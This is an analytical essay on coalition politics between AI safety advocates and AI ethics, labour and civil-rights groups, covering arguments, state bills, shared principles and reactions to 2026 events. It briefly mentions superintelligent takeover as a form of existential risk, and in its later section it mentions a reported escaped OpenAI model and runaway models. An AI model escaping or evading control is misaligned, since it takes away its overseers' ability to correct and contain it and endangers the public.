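In 2025, Anton Leicht, who later praised the FRONTIER Act, made the safety camp's case against a broad alliance in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argues that few people would join a mass movement over technical arguments about loss of control, so its organisers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or discrimination. Because those issues are easier to explain and more popular, he argues, they could gradually take over the movement.

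Leicht also thinks safety policy is a bad fit for a mass movement because its demands have to keep changing. A campaign to halt AI at the level of GPT-4, for example, would have been unworkable within a couple of years. Campaigners also can't observe whether the risk of extinction is falling, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and change tactics when the number stops falling. Politicians could therefore satisfy a broad movement with a popular AI law that did nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

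*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related argument. It compares a safety advocate who comments on other political issues to an astronomer who discovers an approaching asteroid and then tweets about zoning, which would make people start to doubt the asteroid. The post blames the climate movement's association with other left-wing causes for some of its trouble with Republicans, and recommends strict nonpartisanship.

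Commenters disagreed about allying with the left. One thought an alliance would tie the safety movement to people who believe AI is a scam and so reject the movement's basic premise. Another replied that safety advocates' aversion to the left had led many of them to take jobs at AI companies, where they helped speed up the race.

The state bills give Leicht's fear some support. Nebraska and Tennessee each had a bill covering both frontier models and chatbots. The popular chatbot provisions outlasted the frontier provisions in Nebraska and, according to the bill's sponsor, in Tennessee. But the White House, not the parents' groups, had pressed for the change in Tennessee, and Utah's child-safety groups kept defending their whole bill.

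Leicht wants safety groups to work with others, but he prefers narrow organisations that speak for one constituency. He praises Encode for combining youth advocacy with bills against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and safety groups have since done something close to this. On this view, their silence on hiring discrimination could be a deliberate choice to avoid a contested cause, which would be bad news for civil-rights groups hoping for more help later.

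Others in the camp think safety groups are too weak to be choosy about allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so it may need other causes to get onto the agenda. In the same article, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI, and that whichever constituencies organise will decide what the law contains. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion so far between the possible partners, who include striking screenwriters, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence.

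Some safety advocates would change their message but not their goal. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about existential risk will not build the movement needed to win strong policies. This is sensible advice for a campaign, but it makes the camp's real priorities harder to judge. When a safety group talks about children or jobs, it may have come to care about them or may just have found a message that works. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups can use another community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own priorities. A group's lobbying spending is better evidence of its priorities than its press releases.

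### Ideas offered as common ground

Campaigners appeal most often to concerns about corporate power. McCoy told Transformer that lost jobs, surveillance and data centres are symptoms of a deeper problem, which is a small group of unaccountable investors and executives. Economic Security used a similar argument to defend SB 1047, and Guardrails Alliance built its election videos around it. A union and a safety group can both oppose a company on these grounds without agreeing on whether its products could end the world.

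It works less well for deciding what to do about powerful models. Someone who fears biological weapons may want a few closely supervised developers to restrict access to their models, while someone who fears monopoly may want anyone to be able to download and modify them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify a core disagreement between the fields over how much central control is justified, and they find that technical answers are still missing. The state laws have mostly avoided the problem, since a company can publish a safety plan without restricting access to its models, but a licensing law could not avoid it.

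Accountability is a more practical basis for agreement. Both camps can support audits and incident reports, because ethics advocates want companies held responsible for the people their systems harm and safety advocates want them held responsible for the dangers they create. The camps may still disagree about which incidents companies should have to report, as SB 53 showed.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, has proposed a theory that tries to join the two camps' concerns. She distinguishes decisive existential risk, in which a single event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system destroys humanity, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption, slowly weaken institutions until society collapses under a shock that a healthy one would have survived. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want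 researchers to build on this work and treat today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control as points on one continuum of people losing power over their own lives.

If the theory is right, a discrimination law also offers modest protection against catastrophe, and the camps have less reason to compete. Sceptics on the safety side could answer that biased hiring, however unjust, is far removed from human extinction, and that the theory needs to show how one leads to the other. Those on the ethics side could object that discrimination deserves a remedy whether or not it threatens civilisation.

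Advocates have made little visible use of the theory. The joint letters of 2025 mentioned rent-setting software and biological weapons in the same sentence without connecting them. The frontier laws would be difficult to reconcile with the theory. SB 53, for example, counts only single incidents as catastrophes, excluding harm that accumulates. Transformer comes closest to the theory, describing a gradual loss of human control as a natural extension of lost jobs and concentrated power.

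### Did the events of 2026 change minds?

The warnings of 2026 probably did more to spread the safety camp's language than two years of shared letters. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI researchers supported the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. A week later, several consumer and democracy groups signed the letter to Senate leaders that called the risk plausibly existential.

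Advocacy groups reacted differently to the same news, though. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which all signed the letter, had run a petition with Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2025. Civil-rights organisations, which had worked less closely with safety groups, cited the escaped OpenAI model that same week as a reason to protect mortgage applicants. Gebru took reports of runaway models as evidence of shoddy engineering. Each group seems to have taken the incidents as new support for what it already wanted, and groups that had worked with the safety camp were more willing to adopt its explanation.

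That does not prove that cooperation changed anyone's beliefs. The consumer groups may have worked with safety groups because they were already open to the idea. Kammerer and Ingold's Swiss study found no direct effect of cooperation on core beliefs, which is a further reason for doubt. An organisation can also sign a letter even if some of its staff would dispute the letter's strongest sentence.

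Sanders is the most prominent person from outside the safety camp to change his emphasis, and he did so before the summer's incidents. According to Transformer, he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in February 2026, and by late April he was warning that humanity could lose control of AI. He still holds his older concerns. Maréchal, who attended a press conference Sanders held with union leaders that spring, thought he was right about the threat to workers and regretted only his remarks about doom.

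The wider public had been moving in the opposite direction. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Campaigners had talked more about extinction over those two years. The survey came before Coxon's resignation, so it cannot show whether concern rose again in the autumn.
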